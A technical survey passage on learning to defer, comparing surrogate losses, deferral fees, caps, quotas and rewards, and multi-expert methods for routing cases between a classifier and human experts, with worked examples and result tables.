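For comparison, Mozannar and Sontag extended the 2018 objective to several labels and to experts who give no probabilities. With π(x) for the probability of deferring and q_y(x) for the classifier's output for the true label, their version is

L_mix = −(1 − π(x)) · log q_y(x) + π(x) · 1{m ≠ y}.

L_mix is inconsistent because it measures the classifier by log loss and the expert by error rate. At the minimum, the classifier's outputs equal the posteriors, and its expected log loss is the entropy −Σ_y η_y(x) · log η_y(x). The system therefore defers when this entropy is at least the expert's chance of error. With posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, so the system would defer to an expert who errs on 20% of such cases, although the classifier errs on only 10%. Since the entropy is never below the classifier's chance of error, minimising L_mix exactly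 can produce too much deferral but never too little.

L_mix has realizable consistency if scores in the chosen family can be scaled up without leaving the family, as with linear models and neural networks. Suppose the family contains a classifier and deferral rule that together make no errors. Multiplying their scores by a growing constant pushes π towards 0 or 1 and the classifier's output for the true label towards 1 on the cases it keeps, so the loss approaches zero. Conversely, with logarithms in base 2, every system error adds at least one half to the loss, so a loss near zero guarantees few errors.

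L_CE is Bayes-consistent, but Mozannar and colleagues proved in 2023 that it lacks realizable consistency, because it penalises the classifier for missing the true label even on cases the system defers. On a case the expert got right, the lowest possible loss is 1.39, with outputs of one half each for the true label and deferral. If the system defers with an output of 0.98 and gives the true label 0.01, the loss is 4.63, although the final answer is correct. A classifier from a limited family may therefore lose accuracy on the cases it keeps in order to fit cases that the expert will answer. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) later addressed both guarantees together.

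In the CIFAR-10 test, the mixture-of-experts method almost never deferred to any expert with k below 8. Mozannar and Sontag explain that the network eventually fitted its training images perfectly, so its loss there fell to zero, while the expert still had a loss of 2.3 for every wrong answer. This was a failure of training, since the expert was still useful. On new images the network erred almost 10% of the time, and at k = 7 the system trained with L_CE cut the error to 3.5% by deferring.

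They list inconsistency as the reason for this failure, but their explanation suggests that the network memorised its training images. Such a network also makes no errors on those images, so counting errors instead of using log loss would not have helped. They suggest training the classifier and the rejector on different data as a possible remedy.

When Mozannar and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2023, each loss did best where its guarantee applied. On synthetic data that a linear pair could classify without error, the mixture-of-experts loss reached 99.2% accuracy and L_CE reached 89.1%. On CIFAR-10 with k = 5 and a smaller network, L_CE reached 78.5% and the mixture-of-experts loss only 55.0%. The mixture-of-experts system probably deferred every image this time, because 55% is exactly the accuracy of an expert who is perfect on five classes and guesses on the other five.

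## Costs, budgets and rewards for deferring, 2019 to 2026

A deferral rule that minimizes only errors ignores the expert's time. A designer can account for that time by penalizing each deferral or limiting how many cases the expert receives. Either change usually makes the rule stop deferring earlier. A designer can also require or reward deferral, which makes the rule stop deferring later and adds errors.

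### A fee for each consultation

Suppose each deferral costs c, measured in errors. With c = 0.07, the hospital would accept up to seven more errors to save the radiologist a hundred readings. At input x, deferring replaces an expected loss of err_model(x) with one of err_expert(x) + c. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* proves that, for a fixed classifier, the best rule defers exactly when

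err_model(x) > err_expert(x) + c.

With a fee of c per deferral, the expected net gain from deferring shrinks to E[max(0, err_model(X) − err_expert(X) − c)]. The Bayes-optimal rule therefore stops deferring once the classifier's error exceeds the expert's by no more than c at every input, even if the classifier is still worse everywhere.

In the earlier three-stage example, the classifier's error at stage 1 exceeds the expert's by 0.05 on type B and by 0.10 on type C. A fee of 0.07 per deferred case therefore ends deferral on B but not on C. The system's error rises from 0.090 to 0.105, while the expert's share of the cases falls from 50% to 20%. Errors and fees total 0.119, compared with 0.125 if the expert still read both types.

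At stage 2, the expert is still better on type C, but only by 0.05, so the same fee ends deferral completely.

### A fixed amount of human effort

A hospital may have a fixed number of doctors rather than a price per reading. Raghu and colleagues modeled this constraint in 2019, writing f(x, k) for the human error on case x after k units of effort, such as k separate readings. The planner chooses which cases the algorithm answers alone and divides a fixed total of effort among the rest to minimize the total error.

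The practical version gives every case that isn't automated the same human effort. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 readings, automating 800 photographs leaves five readings for each of the other 200. In principle, the ranking described earlier should then use the human error at five readings per photograph.

Having several doctors read the same case can make deferral worthwhile again. At stage 3 of the example, a single doctor errs on 20% of type C cases and the classifier on 18%, so the classifier keeps every case. If the hospital's budget allows an average of one reading per case, it can leave types A and B to the classifier and have five doctors read each type C case. With two labels and independent errors, the majority of the five is wrong on 5.8% of type C cases, and the system's overall error falls from 7.0% to 4.6%. Doctors who look at the same scan may well make the same mistakes,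 so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

### The best rule under a cap

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, derived the best rule for any fixed classifier when the expert can take at most a share b of all cases. Write D(x) = err_model(x) − err_expert(x) for the expert's advantage at x. The rule defers when D(x) > t, where t is the value of τ ≥ 0 that minimises

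τ · b + E[max(0, D(X) − τ)].

The threshold τ acts as a penalty on deferring that is just large enough to keep deferrals within the cap. When τ rises slightly, the first term grows at the rate b and the second shrinks at the rate P(D(X) > τ), the share of cases where the expert's advantage exceeds τ. Raising τ therefore lowers the sum until that share falls to b, where the sum reaches its minimum. If the expert is better on no more than a share b of cases, the minimum is at τ = 0 and the cap has no effect.

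With a cap of 20% at stage 1, a threshold between 0.05 and 0.10 sends only type C to the expert, as the fee of 0.07 did. With a cap of 30%, the threshold is exactly 0.05. Type B's advantage is also exactly 0.05, and the rule defers only when the advantage exceeds the threshold, so all of type B stays with the classifier and a third of the expert's capacity goes unused. Deferring a third of type B would lower the error from 0.105 to 0.100. The 2025 version by Pugnana and colleagues excludes such cases by assuming that the advantage varies continuously. Their threshold is the smallest λ ≥ 0 for which P(D(X) > λ) is within the cap.

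Neither version allows a threshold below zero, so a budget can limit deferral but never force it. At stage 3, the expert's advantage is negative on all three types, so the rule defers nothing whether the cap is 20% or 100%.

The training method of Okati and colleagues applies the same limit. It ranks the n training cases by the classifier's loss minus the human's and trains the classifier on the cases with the lowest values. It keeps at least (1 − b) · n cases, and more if the classifier already has a lower loss than the human on more than that number. It then trains a second network to make the same division for new cases.

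Okati and colleagues tested the method on the tweets described earlier and on 10,000 galaxy images with at least 30 human labels each. They treated the most common human label as the truth. On both datasets, their method had a lower error than every other method compared, including the scores of Raghu and colleagues and the L_CE loss. The best cap was 80% for the tweets and 60% for the galaxies. Under the exact rule, a looser cap cannot increase the error, so a best cap below 100% suggests that the learned classifier or the learned division was imperfect.

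### Changing the price after training

A fee per deferral and a cap on the deferral rate are two ways of setting the same threshold. Soen and colleagues describe the fee as a Lagrange multiplier for the cap, set so that the deferral rate falls to the cap. A designer who has to retrain the rejector for each fee may need many training runs to find the right one.

A 2026 method trains one score for a fixed classifier. The score compares how typical an input is of cases the classifier handles well with how typical it is of cases the expert handles well. The system defers when the score is below a threshold, which the designer can set on validation data to reach a chosen deferral rate.

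The researchers tested the new method on CIFAR-100 and medical images, using a second neural network, usually a larger one, as the expert. On clean data, all the methods performed about equally well. When the researchers added wrong labels, made some classes rare or restricted the expert to a speciality, the new method was usually best or second best. A simpler method, which estimates the difference between the expert's and the classifier's chances of being right, beat it in two of these settings but failed badly in another. The consistency proof covers only one fee and its matching threshold, so only experiments support the good results at other deferral rates.

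Curves of accuracy against deferral rate, like those in this study, run from 0% to 100% deferral. At 100%, every case goes to the expert, including those on which the classifier is better. Past the peak, the designer is forcing deferral, which the optimal rule under a cap on the deferral rate would never do.

Another kind of budget limits spending on experts during training. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that consults at most one expert per labelled training example. The method picks an expert at random and is more likely to request that expert's answer when the deferral rules still under consideration disagree about the expert. It then weights each answer to correct for how likely it was to be requested.

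On ten datasets, accuracy was comparable to that of a method that consults every expert on every example. Training used about 35–40% as many expert answers on datasets with two experts, and less than 30% on those with more. Much of this saving comes from the limit of one answer per example, which alone removes 96% of the answers on a dataset with 26 experts. The simulated experts were always right on one class and guessed on the others. The training budget doesn't change the fee for consulting an expert later, so the optimal rule stops deferring at the same point.

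### An expert with a queue

When deferred cases have to wait, each deferral also delays the cases behind it. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that either answers a query or sends it to a queue for human experts. They assume the experts are always right. The optimal policy defers when the expected cost of the model's error exceeds the marginal cost of deferral, which includes the cost of the review and the expected increase in future costs from a longer queue. This is the rule for a fixed fee with err_expert(x) = 0, except that the fee changes with the queue and the time remaining.

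In their experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, a review 0.25, and each waiting query 0.03 per round. The experts completed a review in 35% of rounds, and the queue could hold eight queries. Their formulas imply that, in the last round, the policy defers a query only if the model's chance of being right is below the following threshold:

| Queries already waiting | Accuracy below which the policy defers |
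|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.09 |
| 8 (full) | deferral impossible |

The highest threshold the optimal policy uses is 0.69. On a set of medical exam questions, the larger of two models was right on 79% of the questions for which it gave the same answer twenty times. The policy therefore never defers those questions, although about a fifth of the model's answers to them are wrong and the expert would correct all of those errors.

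The system also has to learn how accurate the model is, but it can check the model's answer only by deferring the query. A few lucky early results can therefore make it stop deferring a kind of query and never get the feedback that would correct this. Saketos and colleagues address this by using a cautiously low estimate of the model's accuracy, so the system tends to defer more while it has little evidence.

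The experiments measured regret, the extra cost compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies, over 100,000 queries on each of three question sets with two models. A variant of the cautious method had the lowest regret in all six tests. On the medical questions, trusting the model's agreement with itself produced 20 to 65 times as much regret, because agreement there was a poor predictor of accuracy. On two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was more informative, trusting it was generally competitive with the original cautious method.

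### Quotas and rewards

The same threshold can also fall below zero, so that the expert receives cases the classifier would handle better. Suppose that at stage 3 the hospital requires the expert to answer at least 20% of cases. This quota adds the least error if the expert receives the cases where the classifier's advantage is smallest. That advantage is 0.02 on types B and C and 0.08 on type A. Deferring type C raises the system's error from 0.070 to 0.074, while choosing the 20% at random would raise it to 0.080.

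A quota requires deferral however much the classifier improves, but it can add more errors as the classifier gets better. If the classifier became perfect, the same quota would still add errors on at least 2% of all cases, since the expert errs on 10% of cases of types A and B.

A reward ρ for each deferral works like a negative fee. The rule becomes: defer when

err_model(x) > err_expert(x) − ρ.

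At stage 3, a reward of 0.03 restores deferral on types B and C, and the error rises from 0.070 to 0.080. For each stage, the table cells give the types deferred and the system's error, excluding fees and rewards.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors only | B and C, 0.090 | C, 0.074 | none, 0.070 |
| Fee of 0.07 | C, 0.105 | none, 0.084 | none, 0.070 |
| Cap of 20% | C, 0.105 | C, 0.074 | none, 0.070 |
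| Quota of at least 20% | B and C, 0.090 | C, 0.074 | C, 0.074 |
| Reward of 0.03 | B and C, 0.090 | B and C, 0.080 | B and C, 0.080 |

If the classifier improves further, its advantage over the expert can exceed the reward for deferring. When its error falls to 0.06 on type B and 0.15 on type C, its advantage is 0.04 and 0.05 respectively. Both exceed the reward of 0.03, so deferral ends again.

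At any input x, a fixed reward ρ for deferring either stops working once the classifier is good enough or makes the classifier's accuracy irrelevant. The rule defers when err_model(x) > err_expert(x) − ρ. If ρ is larger than err_expert(x), the right-hand side is negative, and the rule always defers because no classifier has an error below zero. Otherwise, the rule stops deferring once err_model(x) is at or below err_expert(x) − ρ, as it is for a perfect classifier.

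With a perfect classifier and a reward of 0.15, the system would defer types A and B to the expert, who would get a tenth of them wrong. The system would then be wrong on 8% of all cases, although the classifier alone would have made no errors.

A smaller reward can be enough for deferral when the input leaves the label uncertain, because no classifier can reach zero error on such inputs. If the most likely label has a posterior probability of 0.6, even the best classifier errs 40% of the time. With any reward above 0.05, the rule would then still defer to an expert who errs 45% of the time.

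Raghu and colleagues considered giving the algorithm's errors a greater weight λ, which has a similar effect. The rule then defers when λ · err_model(x) > err_expert(x). At stage 3, λ = 2 restores deferral on types B and C. But no weight can preserve deferral at an input where the classifier never errs, since λ times zero is still zero. On their retinal photographs, they could identify 44% of the images on which the algorithm made no errors at all, so these would stay automated even with a very large λ. (An absence of errors in a finite test set doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero.)

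### Reasons for accepting extra errors

Raghu and colleagues justify the extra weight by saying that automated errors may be harder to find and correct, or that the people affected may prefer a human's answer. Pugnana and colleagues list systemic bias, lack of accountability and limited generalisation as reasons why full automation is often undesirable. However, they add a cap on deferral, intended to prevent over-reliance on the expert, and don't propose a quota or a reward for deferring.

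Of these reasons for extra deferral, bias is a weak argument for a flat reward, because the reward applies to every deferral, whether or not deferring makes the outcome fairer. In the earlier tweet experiment, the deferring systems treated the two groups of harmless tweets less equally than the classifier alone did. A penalty on unequal error rates, like the one in the 2018 objective, at least targets the problem directly.

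The argument from limited generalisation is about accuracy. Suppose a new scanner at stage 3 might raise the classifier's error on type C from 0.18 to 0.30. If the chance of this is above one in six, the classifier's expected error on type C is higher than the expert's 0.20. The ordinary rule would then defer those cases without any reward for deferring, provided the designer's estimate of err_model(x) includes the risk. A quota is useful here mainly when the designer doesn't trust that estimate.

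A patient may value having a doctor who is accountable for the diagnosis, even if the doctor is wrong slightly more often. But other patients would get wrong diagnoses as a result. At a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year, the stage 3 quota would add 400 errors a year and the reward for deferring would add 1,000. Anyone who defends either policy on grounds of accountability has to argue that accountability is worth that many errors.

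## Later losses and what they corrected, 2022 to 2026

The optimal rule minimises L_CE, the 2020 loss, only when data and the choice of functions are unlimited. From 2022 on, researchers found that systems trained with L_CE in practice can misestimate the expert's accuracy, label cases badly when deferral has a fee, fail to find good pairs of simple models, and get worse as experts are added. Some of these defects cause too much deferral and others too little.

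### Expert accuracies above 100%

A designer can estimate the expert's accuracy p from a model trained with L_CE as q/(1 − q), where q is the model's deferral output. But the softmax allows q to exceed one half, which pushes the estimate above 100%; an output of 0.6, for example, gives an estimated accuracy of 150%.

In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick consider an input with two equally likely labels and an expert who is always right. Outputs of 1/4 for each label and 1/2 for deferral minimize L_CE. Outputs of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 also lead to the correct decision, and look more natural for a perfect expert and a useless classifier, but they imply an expert accuracy of 49, where 1 is perfect. Verma and Nalisnick suspect that training often ends at such solutions. On CIFAR-10, with an expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20%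 on the rest, the implied accuracy exceeded 1 on 39.4% of test images. Even with the implied accuracy capped at 1, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy, was 7.58 percentage points.

When only errors count, a bad estimate of p need not change any decision, because the system compares scores and never computes p. When there is also a fee for deferring, the designer has to subtract it from p, and an overestimate causes too much deferral. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time, the expert is right 84% of the time, and the fee is 0.07. The system should keep the case, because 0.84 − 0.07 = 0.77, which is below 0.80. The correct q is 0.457, but if the network outputs 0.48, the estimate of p rises to 0.92 and the system defers, because 0.92 − 0.07 = 0.85, which is above 0.80.

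The one-vs-all loss of Verma and Nalisnick replaces the single softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no questions: whether each label is the true one, and whether the expert is right. Each score g_i(x) gives its own output u_i = σ(g_i(x)), and the loss is

L_OvA = −log u_y − Σ_(k≠y) log(1 − u_k) − 1{m = y} · log u_⊥ − 1{m ≠ y} · log(1 − u_⊥).

At a given x, the average of the last two terms is −p log u_⊥ − (1 − p) log(1 − u_⊥), which is smallest at u_⊥ = p. By the same argument, the output for each label equals its posterior. The system therefore still follows the optimal rule at the minimum, and its estimate of the expert's accuracy always lies between 0 and 1. On CIFAR-10 the calibration error fell to 3.01 points. Accuracy was similar to or better than that of L_CE on tweets, galaxies and skin lesions. One drawback is that the label outputs no longer have to add up to 1. Verma and Nalisnick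 also warn that one-vs-all training may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

### Whether softmax is to blame

In *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) dispute the diagnosis and attribute the problem to symmetry. L_CE starts from an ordinary classification loss that treats all K + 1 actions alike, so renaming the actions changes nothing. But the posteriors add up to 1, while the expert's accuracy is a separate number between 0 and 1. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues prove that any consistent loss with this symmetry, with or without a softmax, gives an estimate of p with no upper limit unless it is capped afterwards.

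Their asymmetric softmax applies the usual softmax to the K labels alone. For deferral, let S be the sum of exp(g_k) over all labels except the highest-scoring one. The output is

u_⊥ = exp(g_⊥) / (exp(g_⊥) + S).

The output for the highest-scoring label has the same form, with its own score in place of g_⊥. Deferral therefore has the larger output exactly when it has the larger score. With posteriors of 0.7 and 0.3 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, exponentiated scores of 7, 3 and 12 give the correct outputs of 7/10, 3/10 and 12/(12 + 3) = 0.8. Training uses cross-entropy for the labels and binary log loss for whether the expert is right.

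Cao and colleagues compared the losses on CIFAR-100. The table shows results for an expert who was right 75% of the time on 60 classes and guessed on the other 40.

| Loss | Error | Deferral rate | Calibration error | Error with at most 10% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L_CE | 24.1% | 39.8% | 18.7 | 42.3% |
| One-vs-all | 22.8% | 20.2% | 6.1 | 27.2% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 22.5% | 7.4% | 5.6 | 22.5% |

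The L_CE system deferred five times as often as the asymmetric one and still made more errors, so with this expert it probably deferred too much. The last column suggests that its classifier was also poor on the images it would normally have deferred.

The evidence is weaker for an expert who was right 94% of the time on the same classes. With this expert, the L_CE system deferred 59.7% of images with an error of 18.7%, and the asymmetric system deferred 15.3% with an error of 19.3%. The lower deferral rate would save the expert much work, but L_CE had a slightly lower error, so the results don't show that it deferred too much under a rule that counts only errors.

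### A fee that weakens the classifier

In 2022, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found another problem with fees, which arises during training. If each deferral costs c and the worst action costs 1 + c on every case, the cost-sensitive loss behind L_CE becomes

−log q_y(x) − c · Σ_k log q_k(x) − 1{m = y} · log q_⊥(x),

where k runs over all labels. The middle term rewards wrong labels as well as the true one, an effect known as label smoothing. Suppose the input determines the label and the expert always gets this input wrong. The minimum then has an output of (1 + c)/(1 + Kc) for the true label and c/(1 + Kc) for every other label. With c = 0.1, these outputs are:

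| Number of labels | True label | Each wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

The true label always has the highest output, so the loss remains consistent. But the margin shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of labels, and a network trained on limited data can easily confuse two labels. The exact 2020 loss has a milder form of this problem because it uses the cost of the worst action on each case separately. Narasimhan and colleagues acknowledge that it smooths the labels only on cases the expert gets wrong.

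On CIFAR-100, a small network's accuracy on its training images dropped considerably as the fee rose, which means it underfitted. At high fees, where the systems deferred little, systems trained with this loss or a one-vs-all version did much worse than the same network trained alone with ordinary cross-entropy. Underfitting immediately leads to wrong labels on the cases the system keeps. It can also prolong deferral, because the expert will be better than a weak classifier on inputs that a well-trained one could have handled.

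Both of their repairs keep the fee out of the classifier's training. Threshold correction trains once with no fee, using cross-entropy for the labels and a yes-or-no loss for the expert, then applies the fee in the final comparison. The designer can change the fee at any time without retraining. The system's excess loss is at most

(1 + c) · (average total error in the label probabilities) + 2 · (average error in the expert's estimated error rate).

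With a fee of 0.1 and average estimation errors of 0.05 and 0.02, the bound is 0.055 + 0.04 = 0.095.

Post-hoc rejector training instead freezes the classifier and trains only the deferral function, with the fee included in the cost of deferring. At the minimum, the rejector's output is

err_model(x) / (err_model(x) + err_expert(x) + c),

and the system defers when this is above one half, which is the optimal rule for a fixed classifier with a fee. If the classifier errs on 30% of cases like x, the expert on 16%, and the fee is 0.07, the output is 0.57 and the case goes to the expert.

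On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with networks trained on only some of the classes as experts, both repairs did better than the earlier losses at most deferral rates, especially low ones. Threshold correction was slightly ahead there, but rejector training did better in 250 trials on artificial data with linear models, because a linear model could not estimate the posteriors well. Narasimhan and colleagues caution that any weakness in the first classifier carries over to the final system. That classifier also can't adapt to the fee. When the fee is high, the classifier has to answer more cases, and the best classifier in a limited family for those cases may be different.

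### Finding a good pair in a limited family

L_CE can miss a pair that makes no errors, because it also penalizes the classifier on cases the expert will answer. In the example with a generalist and a specialist, this penalty favours the generalist, which leaves the expert with no cases. The defect can therefore cause too little deferral, although whether it causes too little or too much depends on the data.

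Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that finding a good pair of linear classifier and linear rejector is computationally hard, even with two labels and a guarantee that some pair makes no errors. No efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair with an error rate even slightly below one half, unless the complexity classes NP and RP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses an expert who always answers "negative", so the system answers "positive" only where the classifier predicts "positive" and the rejector does not defer. This region is the intersection of two half-spaces, and learning such an intersection from examples was already known to be hard. Without deferral, linear programming efficiently finds a perfect linear classifier whenever one exists.

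This result also limits what a new loss can achieve. For linear models L_CE is convex and therefore easy to minimise, so minimising it could not find every perfect pair unless NP equals RP. A loss with realizable consistency has its minimum at a perfect pair whenever one exists, but for some data no efficient method will find that minimum.

For problems of moderate size, Mozannar and colleagues minimise the number of training errors exactly. Let t_i be 1 if the classifier errs on case i and r_i be 1 if the system defers it. The classifier contributes (1 − r_i) · t_i errors on case i, which equals max(0, t_i − r_i) because both variables are 0 or 1. This substitution turns the task into a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial software can solve. The program has two binary variables per training case, so it doesn't scale to large datasets. The designer can add constraints directly,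 such as a cap on deferral or equal error rates across groups.

For larger problems, they proposed a loss that, apart from a constant factor, is

L_RS = −log(q_y(x) + 1{m = y} · q_⊥(x)).

When the expert is right, this loss counts output on either the true label or deferral as success. In the earlier example where L_CE was 4.63 despite a correct deferral, this loss is 0.01, so fitting the classifier to a case that the expert will answer would barely reduce it. Mozannar and colleagues proved realizable consistency for families that include linear pairs, but left Bayes-consistency open.

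### Two guarantees together

Mao, Mohri and Zhong answered that question in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, which studies a family of losses that replace −log with other non-increasing functions Ψ. They prove both guarantees for costs that count errors. However, their formal setting treats the expert's answer as a function of the input, which doesn't describe an expert with side information.

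Minimizing L_RS can cause too little deferral to experts whose side information gives them a lasting advantage. Suppose two labels are equally likely given x, and an expert with side information is right 60% of the time, whichever label is true. By symmetry, both labels have the same output q at the minimum of L_RS, and deferral has the remaining 1 − 2q. The average loss is then −0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.4. Deferral's output is only 0.2, so the system predicts a label itself and is wrong half the time, although the expert would be wrong only 40% of the time. In this example, the system starts deferring only when the expert's accuracy reaches two thirds.

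The choice Ψ(u) = 1 − u avoids this error. The loss becomes 1 − q_y(x) − 1{m = y} · q_⊥(x), and its average at x is

1 − Σ_y η_y(x) · q_y(x) − p · q_⊥(x).

At the minimum, the whole output is on the action with the largest of these weights. Choosing that action is the optimal rule with or without side information. This result agrees with the 2024 paper's finding that some choices of Ψ work for general costs.

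Mao, Mohri and Zhong also prove bounds for a given family H of functions. These H-consistency bounds limit how far the system's loss can be from the best in H, based on how far the surrogate loss is from its own best. Unlike Bayes-consistency, they apply before training has reached the minimum. Both sides of each bound include a correction because a single function in H may not be best at every input. With deferral, this correction can remain positive even when some pair in H makes no errors, so the bounds don't imply realizable consistency.

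Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the guarantees to several experts in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*. The logarithm no longer works there. If two experts are right on a case, the loss is

Ψ(q_y + q_1) + Ψ(q_y + q_2) − Ψ(q_y),

where q_1 and q_2 are the outputs for deferring to each of them. With Ψ = −log, the last term falls without limit as q_y approaches zero, so training could lower the loss forever by giving the true label less and less. Mao and colleagues therefore require Ψ to stay bounded. They prove realizable consistency for a range of such functions and an H-consistency bound for Ψ(u) = 1 − u. They also give losses with both kinds of guarantee for a classifier that is already fixed.

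### Several experts

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, extended both L_CE and the one-vs-all loss to J experts and proved that both extensions are consistent. The extended L_CE adds one log term for each expert who was right. At its minimum, the label and expert outputs are

η_y(x) / (1 + U) and α_j(x) / (1 + U),

where U is the sum of the experts' accuracies α_j(x). Each accuracy estimate depends on all the deferral outputs, so an error in one spreads to the others. Verma (2022), in *On the Calibration of Learning to Defer Systems*, a master's thesis, reports that the miscalibration gets much worse as experts are added.

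Additional experts also shrink the margins. Suppose the more likely label has a posterior of 0.9 and an expert is right 80% of the time. With one expert, the outputs are 0.50 for the label and 0.44 for the expert. With eight identical copies of that expert, they are 0.122 for the label and 0.108 for each expert. Predicting the label is still correct, but a much smaller error in the network's outputs can now cause it to defer.

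Montreuil and colleagues found a related distortion in training. If n experts are right on a case, the slope of the loss with respect to score i is

(1 + n) · q_i − 1{i is the true label} − 1{i is an expert who was right}.

When six of eight experts are right, the factor in front of q_i is 7, compared with 1 for ordinary cross-entropy. Cases on which many experts agree, which tend to be easy, therefore dominate training, and the network learns less from the difficult cases where the choice between classifier and expert matters most. According to *When More Experts Hurt* (2026), the classifier can underfit for this reason alone, even if deferring carries no penalty.

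That paper's repair rewards only one correct expert per case, the one with the highest current score. The factor is then never more than 2, but the slope for any other correct expert is 2q_i, which is positive, so training lowers that expert's score. If two correct experts have outputs of 0.30 and 0.25, training raises the higher score and lowers the other, so a small initial difference can become permanent. A specialist who is rarely needed can end up with a lower score than a generalist. On artificial data from Montreuil and colleagues, the winner-take-all method never chose the specialist on cases that both got right.

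### Separate outputs for labels and experts

Montreuil and colleagues also found a weakness in the asymmetric softmax. Its expert outputs depend on the label scores, so errors in predicting the experts disturb the classifier, and the disturbance can grow with the number of experts. One-vs-all training avoids this, but its label outputs need not form a probability distribution. They therefore use a softmax over the labels, with outputs p_k(x), and an independent output u_j(x) between 0 and 1 for each expert. With t_j = 1 if expert j was right and 0 otherwise, the loss is

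−log p_y(x) − (λ/J) · Σ_j [t_j · log u_j(x) + (1 − t_j) · log(1 − u_j(x))].

The constant λ sets the total weight of the expert terms. The loss is at its minimum when each p_k(x) equals the posterior and each u_j(x) equals that expert's accuracy. The slope of the loss with respect to an expert's score is (λ/J) · (u_j − t_j), so being right raises the expert's score whatever the other experts do. With one expert and λ = 1, this is the loss that Narasimhan and colleagues used for threshold correction in 2022.

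Montreuil and colleagues prove that the system's excess loss is at most

max{2√2, √(2J/λ)} · √(excess surrogate loss).

If λ is at least J/4, the constant is 2√2, about 2.8, however many experts there are. A comparable bound for L_CE has the constant √(2(J + 1)), about 8.1 for 32 experts. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because raising λ in proportion to J also raises the surrogate loss. For example, if the classifier is perfect and each expert output has an excess log loss of ε, the bound is √(2Jε) whether λ is 1 or J/4.

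They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | System, 8 experts | System, 32 experts | Classifier, 8 experts | Classifier, 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs | 91.8 | 91.9 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| Classifier trained alone | 91.0 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 90.8 |
| Winner-take-all | 85.8 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
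| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0 | 78.3 | 83.1 | 68.0 |
| Loss with Ψ(u) = 1 − u | 70.3 | 70.3 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

Only the system with separate outputs did better than a classifier trained alone, and only by about one percentage point. The loss with Ψ(u) = 1 − u has the strongest guarantees of the methods in the table, but the classifier trained with it did little better than guessing among ten classes. Montreuil and colleagues point out that the gradients of this loss nearly vanish when the network's outputs for all correct actions are small, so training may never recover from a bad start. On a dataset of forest types, with five models as experts, the system trained with this loss deferred every case.

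On the forest data, the system with separate outputs was right on 93.4% of cases, while its classifier alone was right on 94.1%. By these figures, it deferred too much and would have done slightly better by never deferring. With separate outputs, the experts' answers also no longer affect the label scores directly, so the classifier can specialise only through the parts of the network it shares with the expert outputs. If both are linear models on the raw input, they share nothing, so the classifier is the same as under separate training, and its weakness in the two-group example of 2020 returns.

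### The same stopping point

None of these losses was meant to change the optimal rule. With posteriors of 0.9 and 0.1 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, the one-vs-all loss, the asymmetric softmax and the separate outputs all give 0.9 for the likelier label and 0.8 for deferral at the minimum. L_CE gives 0.50 and 0.44, and the loss with Ψ(u) = 1 − u gives 1 and 0. Under all five, the classifier keeps the case but would defer it to an expert who is right 95% of the time. An ideal learner therefore stops deferring under every loss here except L_RS once no expert is more accurate than the classifier at any input. Under L_RS, it can stop sooner when the expert has side information.

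Even when the designer can train every model that might answer, and the models may improve during training, the best router still sends each input to the model with the lowest expected error plus cost. For this setting, Liu and colleagues propose a loss based on the hinge function, which is zero once the scores have a large enough margin. With T models and K labels, the system's excess loss is at most T(K − 1) times the excess surrogate loss. Halving the excess surrogate loss halves this bound, whereas halving a square-root bound requires cutting the excess surrogate loss to a quarter.

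A trained system's deferral rate alone is weak evidence about the expert. A system may defer every case because its classifier never learned, as on the forest data, or defer almost none because it memorised its training images, as the mixture-of-experts systems did in 2020. The designer has to compare the expert and the classifier on the same cases to find out whether the expert is still better on any of them.

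## Telling where the human is still better, 2023 to 2026

The optimal rule compares err_model(x) with err_expert(x), but nobody observes either number, because a single case shows only whether an answer was right. The designer has to estimate both error rates by pooling similar cases, and the estimates depend on which cases are grouped together. Data on the expert are usually scarcer. A hospital can run its classifier on every scan with a confirmed diagnosis, but it can check a radiologist only on the scans she has read.

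### How finely the rejector must sort cases

Theorem 4.1 of Nalisnick and colleagues is the earlier result that the rejector's groups must separate the human's cases from the rest. It assumes that the rejector gives each group a calibrated score ρ, equal to the human's true average accuracy in that group. If there is only one group, ρ is her overall accuracy, and if every input x has its own group, ρ is her accuracy at x.

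The rejector defers when ρ exceeds the classifier's stated confidence. Let D* be the set of inputs where the human's actual accuracy exceeds that confidence. If there are no ties and the classifier's confidence is constant within each group, the rejector is optimal exactly when every group lies entirely inside or entirely outside D*, ignoring sets of probability zero.

The proof handles each group separately, with c as the classifier's confidence in that group. If the human's accuracy is above c at every input in the group, her average accuracy is also above c, so the rejector correctly defers the whole group. If her accuracy is below c at every input, the rejector correctly keeps the whole group. If her accuracy is above c at some inputs and below it at others, the rejector still makes only one decision for the group, which is wrong for some of the inputs.

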